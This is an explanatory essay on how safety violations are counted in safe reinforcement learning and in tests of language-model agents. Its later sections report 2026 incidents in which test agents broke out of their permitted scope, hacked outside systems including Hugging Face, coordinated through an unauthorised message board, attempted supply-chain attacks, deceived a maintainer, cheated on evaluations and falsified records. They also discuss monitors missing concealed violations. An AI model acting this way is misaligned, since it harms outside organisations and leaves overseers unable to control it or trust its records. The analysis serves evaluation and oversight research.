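Tuning can change which method performs best, as in CRAX, but published counts usually leave out the violations in the rejected runs. Suppose developers try 20 settings with three seeds each and report an average of 50 violations per run for the setting they chose. If they chose the setting with the fewest violations, the other 19 averaged at least 50 per run too, so the 60 runs had at least 3,000 violations in total.

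Rahtz and colleagues chose their reward model's settings by running the agent in the arena that stood for the real world, and they acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world task. ReQueST's training count includes only contractors' mistakes, so it omits any falls in those runs. R2D2's count also omits falls from the runs used to tune four of its settings. Testing every combination of just two values for each setting would take 16 runs and, at 900 falls per run, produce 14,400 falls.

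A developer can tune some settings without adding violations. Slack and colleagues tried various network sizes and learning rates for SAFER's skills, which a developer can compare on existing recordings without moving the arm. They also varied how strictly SAFER limits the agent to actions it rates as safe, but to see the effect they had to train the agent on task 5 again for each limit. With the limit they chose, one such run had about 1,700 violations.

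These experiments did no damage because they all took place in simulators. A simulated arm can hit a box a million times and use only some electricity, and a developer may even want more simulated crashes if they reveal new hazards. Prior data and tuning runs matter when the same procedure moves to a physical robot, to people or to a live service. If a company tunes a medication reminder by testing 20 settings on its customers, it exposes a new group to each setting, and the final result leaves out the customers who got the 19 rejected versions.

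### A fair account

A fair account therefore lists violations by where they happened and who bore the harm. Suppose developers advertise a hospital delivery robot with "50 collisions per training run". The full account might look like this:

| Where the collisions happened | Number | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of earlier robots on the wards | 30 | Patients and staff |
| Simulator and imagined trajectories | 500,000 | Nobody |
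| Test hall, 19 rejected settings | 2,850 | The developers, who paid for repairs |
| Test hall, three runs with the final setting | 150 | The developers, who paid for repairs |
| Final tests on an empty ward | 4 | The hospital, in damaged furniture |
| First year of use | 12 | Patients and staff |

Adding up the rows would be pointless, since the simulator would account for nearly all of the total. The 12 collisions with patients and staff may well matter more than the 3,000 in the test hall. If doubling the work in the test hall could prevent half of those 12, a developer should probably do it, even if the advertised figure gets worse.

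The 30 recorded collisions are harder to assign. If the earlier robots were making deliveries anyway, the new method caused none of them. Rahtz and colleagues make this argument for recordings of people doing tasks they would have done regardless. But if the developers staged the collisions to get training data, as Kazantzidis and colleagues staged their trips onto the grass, all 30 count toward the new method's total.

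The account should also count near misses separately from collisions. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches the robot and stops any run that looks unsafe, and the system learns from those stops which states to avoid. The person may stop a run before anything has gone wrong, so a cautious supervisor can produce many "unsafe" recordings without any collisions. If the two are counted together, a hospital may appear to have the most dangerous robot only because its supervisor is the most careful.

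## Comparing methods that trade performance for fewer violations

A hospital delivery robot that never leaves its charger has no collisions, but it also delivers nothing. If robots were compared by violation count alone, no working robot could rank above it. Comparisons should therefore also include a measure of performance, such as return or completed deliveries.

This problem arose when *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) compared safe-learning methods in a car racing game. An episode counts as a violation if any wheel skids. PPO-Lagrangian had violations in about 101 of its first 200 training episodes and in none of the next 800, because its car had learned to stand still. Its cumulative violation rate therefore fell from 51% after 200 episodes to 10% after 1,000, but its return was −3.2, below the 3.9 that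 random driving earns. FOCOPS had violations in 581 of its 1,000 episodes, but its car did drive and earned a return of 23.4.

The performance measure shouldn't also reward safety. Simulated walking robots usually earn a small bonus for every step on which they stay upright, so a robot that just stands still can earn a respectable return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed this bonus from its tasks so that the return would mainly measure how far the robot moved.

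### When a penalty prevents learning

Ma and colleagues' own method, conservative and adaptive penalty (CAP), learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan. The model makes mistakes, especially early on, so CAP adds a margin to each cost that it predicts:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\kappa\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* is the model's uncertainty about the action's result, and κ sets how cautious the agent is. After each episode, CAP raises κ if the real cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

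Ma and colleagues compared this with versions in which κ never changes. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. After 100 training episodes, the results were:

| κ | Return | Final cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 1,092.9 | 111.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
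| Adaptive | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 |

With κ at 10, the robot never broke the limit, but it didn't learn to run. Its return was lower than that of random actions, −29.3. A large κ makes every unfamiliar movement look too risky, so the agent doesn't collect the experience that would make its model more certain.

The violation count is zero both for this robot and for the one with κ at 1, even though the latter ran fairly well. The adaptive version scored a third higher than the robot with κ at 1 but had 1.7 violations. Ma and colleagues conclude that adapting κ gives a better balance than any fixed value, but someone who can't accept any violations would choose a κ of 1. The fixed values are a factor of ten apart, so a value between 0.1 and 1 might have done as well as the adaptive version.

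Raising κ from 0 to 0.1 increased the return and reduced the violations, so more caution doesn't always reduce performance. But more caution can make training less safe. In the racing game, there were 52.0 violations in 200 episodes with a κ of 10, compared with 30.3 with a κ of 1.

The adaptive version had 93.3 violations in that game, with a return of 21.7. Ma and colleagues still rank it as the safest, because they compare only versions that learned "non-trivial driving behavior". Some minimum level of performance is necessary, but the choice of minimum can change which version ranks as safest. The version with κ at 1 had a return of 6.2, so it would rank as safest if the minimum return were 5 but would be excluded if it were 10.

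### Choosing how cautious to be

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces CSC, a method that lets a designer set the level of caution directly through a threshold χ, the highest acceptable chance of failure per episode. CSC trains a network to overestimate the chance that an action will lead to failure. The agent then draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and avoids those with high estimates.

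CSC was tested on five simulated tasks with four seeds. Two tasks involved steering around traps, two involved pushing a block with a robot arm, and one involved a four-legged robot walking without falling. With χ at 3%, CSC's failure rate in training was up to 50% lower than that of earlier methods, and its reward was similar or better.

When Bharadhwaj and colleagues made χ stricter, CSC failed less often but its reward rose more slowly. Even with χ at 0, it failed quite a few times because the network's estimates are poor early in training.

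*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* varies the limit χ for its own method, CSC, but keeps it at 3% for the methods it compares CSC with. The experiment therefore shows that CSC was safer at that setting. It doesn't show whether constrained policy optimisation, for instance, would have matched CSC's failure rate with a stricter limit, or how much reward it would have lost.

Thomas and colleagues control caution through a penalty, *C*. Their method, safe model-based policy optimisation (SMBPO), predicts a few steps ahead and treats a violation as the start of an endless run of steps that each have a reward of −*C*. They prove that the best policy never chooses an unsafe action if

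$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

where the reward per step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, γ is the discount factor, and a violation follows at most *H* steps after it has become unavoidable. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and *H* = 10, *C* has to exceed about 0.106. At that value, the endless penalty cancels out the most that the agent could earn in the 10 steps before the crash, which is about 9.6 after discounting.

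The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness and, in its simplest form, that the agent knows exactly how the environment works. Under these assumptions, raising *C* further does not reduce the best policy's reward, because that policy never incurs the penalty. In practice, Thomas and colleagues found that a larger *C* led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. The trade-off therefore arises while the agent is still learning and its predictions are imperfect.

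The SMBPO paper also plots return against the total number of violations so far, instead of against training time. On four tasks with five seeds, SMBPO reached similar or better returns than the methods that don't learn a model of the environment, with a fraction of their violations. These plots are useful when limiting violations matters more than training quickly, as it would on a fragile robot, but they don't show how long training took. Two agents can have the same curve even if one needs ten times as many training steps.

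### When the curves cross

A curve of this kind follows one setting through training. To find out what a method can do with more or less caution, researchers have to train it at several settings and plot the result of each. Suppose method A can reach a return of 100 with 40 violations, or 70 with 10. Method B can reach 90 with 20 violations, or 60 with 15. If a paper reports only one setting per method, there are four possible comparisons:

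| Reported for A | Reported for B | Fewer violations | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with 40 | 90 with 20 | B | A |
| 100 with 40 | 60 with 15 | B | A |
| 70 with 10 | 90 with 20 | A | B |
| 70 with 10 | 60 with 15 | A | A |

Either method can look safer, depending on which settings the researchers happened to report. Under Safety Gym's dominance rule, one method beats the other only in the last comparison, and a reader who saw only that comparison would wrongly conclude that A is always better.

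The full curves are more useful for choosing between A and B. If results between two settings lie on a straight line, each extra violation adds 1 unit of return for A and 6 for B. The curves cross at 18 violations and a return of 78. A is the better choice for a designer who can accept between 10 and 18 violations. Between 18 and 30, B is better because it reaches a return of 90 with 20 violations, while A reaches 90 with 30. Above 30, A is better again.

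The straight lines are only a guess at the results of intermediate settings. A developer who used A's bolder setting for one training run in three would average 20 violations and a return of 80, but no single run would have that result. The developer can find out what an intermediate setting does only by training with it.

If producing a full curve is impractical, researchers can compare the methods' returns at matched safety, adjusting each method until the violation counts are about equal. The dead-end avoidance study did this for violations in final tests. In the example, A has the higher return at 15 violations (75 to 60), but B has the higher return at 20 (90 to 80). A matched comparison is therefore valid only near the violation level used, which should be one that somebody would accept in practice.

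Curves also need many more training runs. With five settings and ten seeds per setting, each method needs 50 runs on every task. Each method should get the same number of settings, because a method with more settings has more chances to produce a good point by chance.

### Successes per violation

A single score avoids the need to interpret a curve. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) divides the number of successes during training by the number of violations. In the paper's method, a recovery policy takes over when danger is near. The paper reports that this method scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best one on six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on a real surgical research robot.

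A plain ratio can favour a method that does very little. One that succeeds 10 times with 1 violation scores 10, and one that succeeds 900 times with 100 violations scores 9. To avoid dividing by zero, Thananjeyan and colleagues add 1 to both counts:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}$$

This reverses the ranking in the example, because the scores become 5.5 and 8.9. But the problem remains, because a method with 20 successes and 1 violation scores 10.5 and again beats the one with 900 successes.

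The extra 1 also gives a robot that does nothing a score of 1. A robot with 50 successes and 60 violations scores only 0.84, so it ranks below the idle one. The first violation also lowers the score far more than later ones. A robot with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, and one violation halves that to 50. For the robot with 900 successes, a 101st violation lowers the score by only 1%.

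Averaging the score over seeds can make one lucky run look like a general advantage. Suppose all ten runs of a method have 99 successes, nine of them have 9 violations, and the tenth has none. The nine runs score 10 each and the tenth scores 100, so the average is 19, almost twice the typical result.

A clearer alternative is to state how many successes, *w*, one violation cancels, so that people who disagree about the tradeoff can see what they disagree about. The first method in the example then scores 10 − *w* and the second scores 900 − 100*w*, so the second is better as long as *w* is below about 9. For a robot that sometimes knocks over a toy block, *w* might be 2, but for a robot that injures people, no sensible *w* would make either method acceptable.

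These faults don't seem to have decided the results for Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that the older methods completed the tasks about as often but with many more violations. In a task that required lifting one block out of a group without toppling any, the better version of Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest violations, so it would rank first under any value of *w*. For that task, they also plotted successes and violations at several settings of this version and of three older methods, which is more informative than the ratio.

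The ratio of successes to violations may still have influenced the main comparison, because every method was tuned to maximise it. The comparison therefore shows each method only at its highest ratio, and some users might prefer a setting with many more successes, even if it had more violations per success.

### Up to a target return, or over a fixed budget

Another common score counts the violations that a method needs to reach a chosen return. It guards against idle agents, because an agent that does nothing never reaches the target. Counting violations over a fixed number of training steps gives no such protection. The results of Ma and colleagues in HalfCheetah show how far apart the two scores can be:

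| Method | Return after 100 episodes | Violations | Return after 1,000 episodes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 1,456.3 | 1.7 | not run | not run |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 670.2 | 0 | 1,436.8 | 108.0 |
| FOCOPS | 456.0 | 0 | 1,591.4 | 202.8 |
| PPO | 670.2 | 0 | 2,791.3 | 378.0 |

Over 100 episodes, CAP is the only one of the four methods with any violations. But the other three have none only because their robots can't yet run fast enough to break the speed limit. Even plain PPO, which ignores cost, has none. PPO-Lagrangian's results are identical to PPO's, which makes sense if its penalty stayed at zero while the cost was below the limit.

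CAP looks by far the safest method for reaching a return of about 1,440. It did so with fewer than 2 violations, while PPO-Lagrangian had 108 by the end of its run. PPO-Lagrangian may have come close to that return earlier, with fewer violations, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Counting violations only until an agent reaches a target return favours fast learners and leaves out later violations. Suppose one agent reaches the target after 200 episodes with 20 violations and keeps violating at the same rate. Another reaches it after 1,000 episodes with 30 violations and has none after that. The first agent looks safer by this measure, but after 5,000 episodes it has 500 violations and the second has 30.

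Comparing methods at a target score is right if training stops there and violations during training are the main concern. Comparing them at a fixed training budget suits an agent that will keep learning for a known period, whatever score it reaches. A target score also requires a rule for runs that never reach it, because leaving them out would favour methods that often fail to learn.

### A frozen model that adapts in use

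Some agents keep improving after deployment without being retrained. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on records of a teacher that first explores a task and then performs it well. On a new task, the transformer adapts its behaviour to the history of its own episodes while its parameters stay frozen. It makes early mistakes during deployment that resemble those of an agent in training.

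The basic method is Safe AD, which also sees how much of its cost budget remains. A-Lag adds a prediction of each action's immediate cost and a Lagrangian penalty weight λ, which it adjusts after every episode. The probability of each action becomes

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat{c}(a)}$$

where $\hat{c}(a)$ is the predicted cost. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, a λ of 1 changes their probabilities to 73% and 27%. A third method, CDT, receives a target return and a budget but has no such correction.

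Each test task ran for 10 to 50 episodes, with a budget drawn at random. The table shows results from three of the five environments, averaged over three seeds. In DarkRoom, the agent must find a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. In the other two, a robot must run without exceeding a hidden speed limit. The last column is the excess cost divided by the violation rate, which gives the average overshoot of the violating episodes.

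| Environment | Method | Final return | Violation rate | Excess cost | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | Safe AD | 0.894 | 0.229 | 0.60 | 2.6 |
| DarkRoom | A-Lag | 0.832 | 0.180 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| DarkRoom | CDT | 0.010 | 0.108 | 0.43 | 4.0 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 350.9 | 0.356 | 2.17 | 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 286.4 | 0.184 | 2.23 | 12 |
| Ant | CDT | 387.0 | 0.364 | 40.5 | 111 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 206.7 | 0.123 | 2.46 | 20 |
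| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 218.5 | 0.158 | 1.99 | 13 |
| HalfCheetah | CDT | 284.9 | 0.239 | 20.2 | 85 |

CDT violates the budget least often in DarkRoom, but it doesn't find the goal, and A-Lag is slightly safer by excess cost. Kwon and colleagues trained CDT with the same settings as the other methods instead of tuning it separately, so its failure may be weak evidence of what CDT could do.

In Ant, A-Lag exceeds the budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much each time, so the two have almost the same excess cost. A-Lag also earns 18% less. Whether A-Lag is safer depends on the kind of harm. If every breach shuts the robot down, halving the number of breaches may be worth the lost return. If damage grows in proportion to the excess, A-Lag does about as much damage as Safe AD and earns less. CDT's violation rate is almost the same as Safe AD's, but its excess cost is nearly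 19 times as high. Comparing only return and violation rate would make CDT look like a reasonable choice.

A-Lag's adjustable penalty accounts for only 0.026 of the 0.172 reduction in its violation rate in Ant. With λ held at zero, the rate was already 0.210. The penalty also raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. With λ at zero, A-Lag chooses actions the same way as Safe AD and was trained with the same objective. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two could come from variation between training runs.

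The final return is also averaged over only the last three episodes, while the violation rate covers all of them. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag's final return is 11.8 higher than Safe AD's, but over all episodes the returns are 242.6 and 242.5. A-Lag therefore has almost no advantage in return when both measures cover the same period, and the choice is between more frequent violations and larger ones.

A-Lag does not have both a lower violation rate and a higher final return than Safe AD in any of the five environments, so neither method dominates. Some other pairs of methods are easier to compare because their returns are similar. In CarGoal, where a simulated car has to find a hidden goal, A-Lag succeeded in 46.1% of its final episodes and CDT in 46.8%, but A-Lag's violation rate was 16.4% and CDT's was 27.0%, so A-Lag is clearly preferable there. In DarkRoom, A-Lag had a final return of 0.832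 and a violation rate of 18.0%, while a version with a constant λ of 0.3 had a return of 0.831 and a violation rate of 19.0%, so adapting λ during deployment seems to have helped only a little.

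## Language-model agents: counting violations in training, tests and use

In almost all the experiments so far, violations in training hurt nobody, because the robots, cars and patients were simulated. Language-model agents often lack that protection because they are trained and tested on real computers. Such an agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, read the results and continue for many steps without human input. If one of those tools has internet access, a violation during development can damage other people's systems.

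Counts of deployment violations normally start when the developer releases the model. For language-model agents, this would leave out several of the most serious violations of 2026, which happened in tests.

### Tests that reach other people's computers

Anthropic has described four incidents involving its Claude models in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The same actions would have been harmless in the simulation the testers thought they were running.

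Released models usually run with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. Testers also switch these off to find out what a model can do, so an agent can be freer to do harm in a test than when a customer uses it.

The largest of these incidents happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that several of its models, running under reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in a product. But this is OpenAI's own claim, and the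 independent investigators who examined the attack did not set out to check it.

The attack also belongs only partly to the test phase. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

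Training can also reinforce rule-breaking, because an agent that breaks a rule and still passes the task is rewarded. A separate cost signal for violations, as in Safety Gym, would discourage it, but only if the training environment detected the violation. An environment that only checks whether a program works would not detect a break-in at another company.

### One attack, 700 agents or 70,000 messages

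The fullest independent account of the July attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages. The investigators' figures give at least four possible counts:

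| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Attacks on Hugging Face | 1 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | about 700 |
| Agents that used the unauthorised message board | about 1,200 |
| Messages and files on the board | over 70,000 |

The number of attacks matters most to someone planning for emergencies, while the number of agents better shows how widespread the behaviour was. The message count is the least useful measure of harm, since many messages had nothing to do with Hugging Face. METR estimates that even on the afternoon of 11 July, during the attack, only about 60% of the messages and files concerned it.

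The number of attacks and the number of agents involved can move in opposite directions. Suppose OpenAI has two attacks the following year, with five agents in each. The number of attacks has doubled, but the number of participating agents has fallen from 700 to 10. Someone could accurately report either an improvement or a decline, depending on which count they used.

The share of agents that misbehaved also depends on which agents are included in the total. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. Those 700 agents were 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI had started if there were 20,000, and less than 1% if there were 90,000. The 58% figure describes agents that had already found the board, so it can't be used to predict what an isolated agent would do.

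Both percentages are less certain than a sample of 700 cases would normally imply. The usual formulas for the margin of error assume that each agent decides independently, but these agents shared information and gave one another work. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. An agent that joins an attack because hundreds of others are already taking part adds little evidence about how often such attacks start, so for estimating that frequency, the sample is closer to one test than to tens of thousands.

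The tasks were also unusual, in that many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended because of faults nobody had noticed. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Similar agents with solvable tasks might have launched a much smaller attack or none.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to break into simulated company networks. A run is one agent's attempt at the task, much like an episode. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and deceived its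 maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. That makes Mythos 5 look 8.5 times as bad, but only if both models had the same number of runs. They didn't:

| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 0.40 |
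| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The 9 follows from the other figures, since both of Sol's actions came from one run and Mythos 5 committed all the remaining violations. Correcting for the number of runs reduces the ratio to about 7 for both actions and runs. If all the runs were independent, two equally risky models would differ by at least this much by chance only about 2% of the time.

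The 19 actions weren't independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, and AISI says most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The 2% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour, though it still supports that conclusion.

The other five models in the table had no violations, but they averaged only about nine runs each, which is too few to show that any of them is safe. A model with nine clean runs could still have a true violation rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence, a range that includes the 20.9% for Mythos 5.

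The instructions also varied. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to have no solution within the permitted network. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage this kind of rule-breaking, but it also saw violations in runs with correct instructions. A fair comparison between Mythos 5 and Sol would require knowing how many faulty prompts each received.

The prompt also left some boundaries unstated. OpenAI points out that it named the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but didn't explain what they could do with their internet access, which AISI had provided so that they could download tools. The lack of a rule seems a poor excuse for deceiving a stranger into accepting malicious code, but it matters for milder cases, such as opening an account on an outside website, because an agent arguably can't violate a rule nobody gave it. In Safety Gym,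 breaking the vase didn't count because nobody had given it a cost. AISI, by contrast, counted actions it had never thought to forbid, which is better for finding new hazards but leaves more to the judgment of whoever reads the records.

### What a rate of 29.2% measures

AISI then built a test in which the same kind of behaviour could do no damage, because language models simulated the whole exercise, including everything the agent saw of the internet (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the classifiers off. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people rely on. The older GPT-5.5 never completed one on a forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

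It would be wrong to conclude that Astra attacks somebody in 29.2% of the tasks that customers give it. A rough estimate for deployment needs two more numbers:

$$\text{attacks per task}\approx f\times a\times m$$

Here *f* is the share of tasks that put the agent in a situation like the test, *a* is the share of those situations in which it carries out an attack if nothing intervenes, and *m* is the share of those attacks that the safeguards miss. The test estimates only *a*. Suppose *a* is 29.2% and the safeguards miss 5% of attacks. If one task in 10,000 resembles the test, they would miss about 1.5 attacks per million tasks. If one task in 100 does, they would miss about 150. Both values of *f* are invented, but the hundredfold difference shows that the 29.2% is of little use for estimating attacks in deployment unless *f* is known.

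Even the estimate of *a* may be inaccurate. AISI's main worry is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. This could bias the estimate in either direction, since a model might avoid an attack because it is being tested or carry one out because nothing in the simulation is real.

Supervision also affects the results. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the test may overstate the danger from an agent with an attentive supervisor, but it is more realistic for an agent that works unattended. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed some attacks,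 so unclear instructions can't fully explain its behavior.

The 29.2% rate is most useful for comparing how models behave in the same situations when nothing stops them. It corresponds to a robot policy's violation rate with its safeguard off. By that measure, Astra was worse than its predecessor.

OpenAI says its own tests show the opposite ranking, with Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, its evidence also includes a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

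Both rankings can be correct. Training might have taught Astra to respect boundaries in familiar kinds of task while leaving a weakness in the situations that AISI took from earlier incidents. Suppose 99% of tasks are routine and 1% resemble AISI's test. If Sol oversteps in 2% of routine tasks and Astra in none, and AISI's figures hold for the remaining 1%, their overall rates would be about 2.0% and 0.3%. Astra would overstep less often but carry out more supply-chain attacks. Which model is safer would depend on how bad a routine overstep is compared with an attack on software that thousands of people use.

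### Is a cheat a success or a failure?

Violations can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result.

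Sol's horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule. It is 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

A small example shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four tasks are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the same ten results would put the horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks, depending on how cheating is counted. The few long tasks have particular influence on the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five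 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

Each rule makes an assumption about what would have happened without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which probably understates its ability. Dropping cheating runs assumes that the tasks were otherwise typical, but a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't solve. METR found that dropping these runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Counting a cheating run as a success measures how well the model can get a passing score, which matters to someone worried that an agent can fool a test, but not to someone who wants working software.

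Depending on this choice, Sol's estimated horizon is either shorter or far longer than the estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR relied partly on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

Even the usual rule works only if the evaluators notice the cheating. If they missed two of the four cheats in the example, those would count as honest successes and the rate would be 50% instead of 30%. The reporting rule that looks safest would then give higher scores to models that hide their violations better. Reporting honest successes, detected cheating and failures separately would be clearer, for the same reason that Ray and colleagues kept reward and cost separate.

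METR's problem was not an isolated one. In July, AISI (2026) reported cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability tests.

### Violations found late or never

A count of violations by agents on the internet includes only those that somebody has found, because nobody records them all the way a simulator records every collision. In late September 2026, Help Net Security reported that Australia's prime minister had confirmed a break-in by an OpenAI agent at the country's Medicare statistics portal, where it accessed public and non-public files. A count of public incidents made before the case came to light would have omitted it, with no sign that anything was missing.

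Developers can be late to learn of their own violations. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the events of July from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. According to this timeline, OpenAI discovered its responsibility for the attack only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. AISI was quicker, but its security team noticed unusual traffic only on 28 July, three days after the violations in its tests began. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It is now checking past tests for violations it may have missed.

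Anthropic used an automated scan to search transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample for testing a search method. If the method detects each serious incident with probability *q*, it finds all four with probability *q*⁴, which is still 5% when *q* is about 47%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that misses half of all serious incidents. It is also weak evidence of how well the method finds other kinds of incidents, since all four came from tests by the same partner and probably left similar traces.

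Comparing two separate searches makes it possible to estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 violations and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so its 15 are probably about half of all violations, which suggests a total of about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all violations are equally easy to find. Violations that the agent has concealed are hard for both teams to find, so the true total would tend to be higher than the estimate.

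Concealment makes these counts less reliable. In the July incident, METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. A small share of the activity was missing from the data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

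Better detection can make a developer look worse. Suppose one company has 10 violations per 1,000 runs and finds 90% of them, while another has 20 and finds 30%. The first company would report 9 and the second would report 6. A regulator who set fines by the reported number would fine the safer company more, and would give both companies a reason to look less carefully.

METR draws a similar conclusion about the misbehaviour it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol. It is somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating and the attempts to conceal it, because the same monitoring would probably catch more serious misbehaviour. If a later model showed far fewer violations, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, either a high or a low count could be bad news. Developers can partly resolve this problem by planting known violations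 in the records and measuring how many the monitors find. If the monitors still find 95% of the planted violations but they find fewer real ones, better behaviour is the more likely explanation, provided that the planted violations are as well hidden as the real ones.

### Safety cases for a training run

If a training run can harm outsiders, the developer needs some reason to think it is safe before starting it. The final test comes too late to provide one. One proposal is to use safety cases, which come from older safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea earlier, holding that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as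 to deploy. It counts training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI likewise accepts that a model with Astra's hacking abilities needs safeguards during development and before deployment.

A count of past violations isn't enough to show that a future training run will have few violations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1 million episodes and wants to show that the expected number of serious violations is below one. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3 million earlier episodes without a serious violation. Those episodes would also come from earlier policies, and training is meant to change the policy, so the violation rate may change too.

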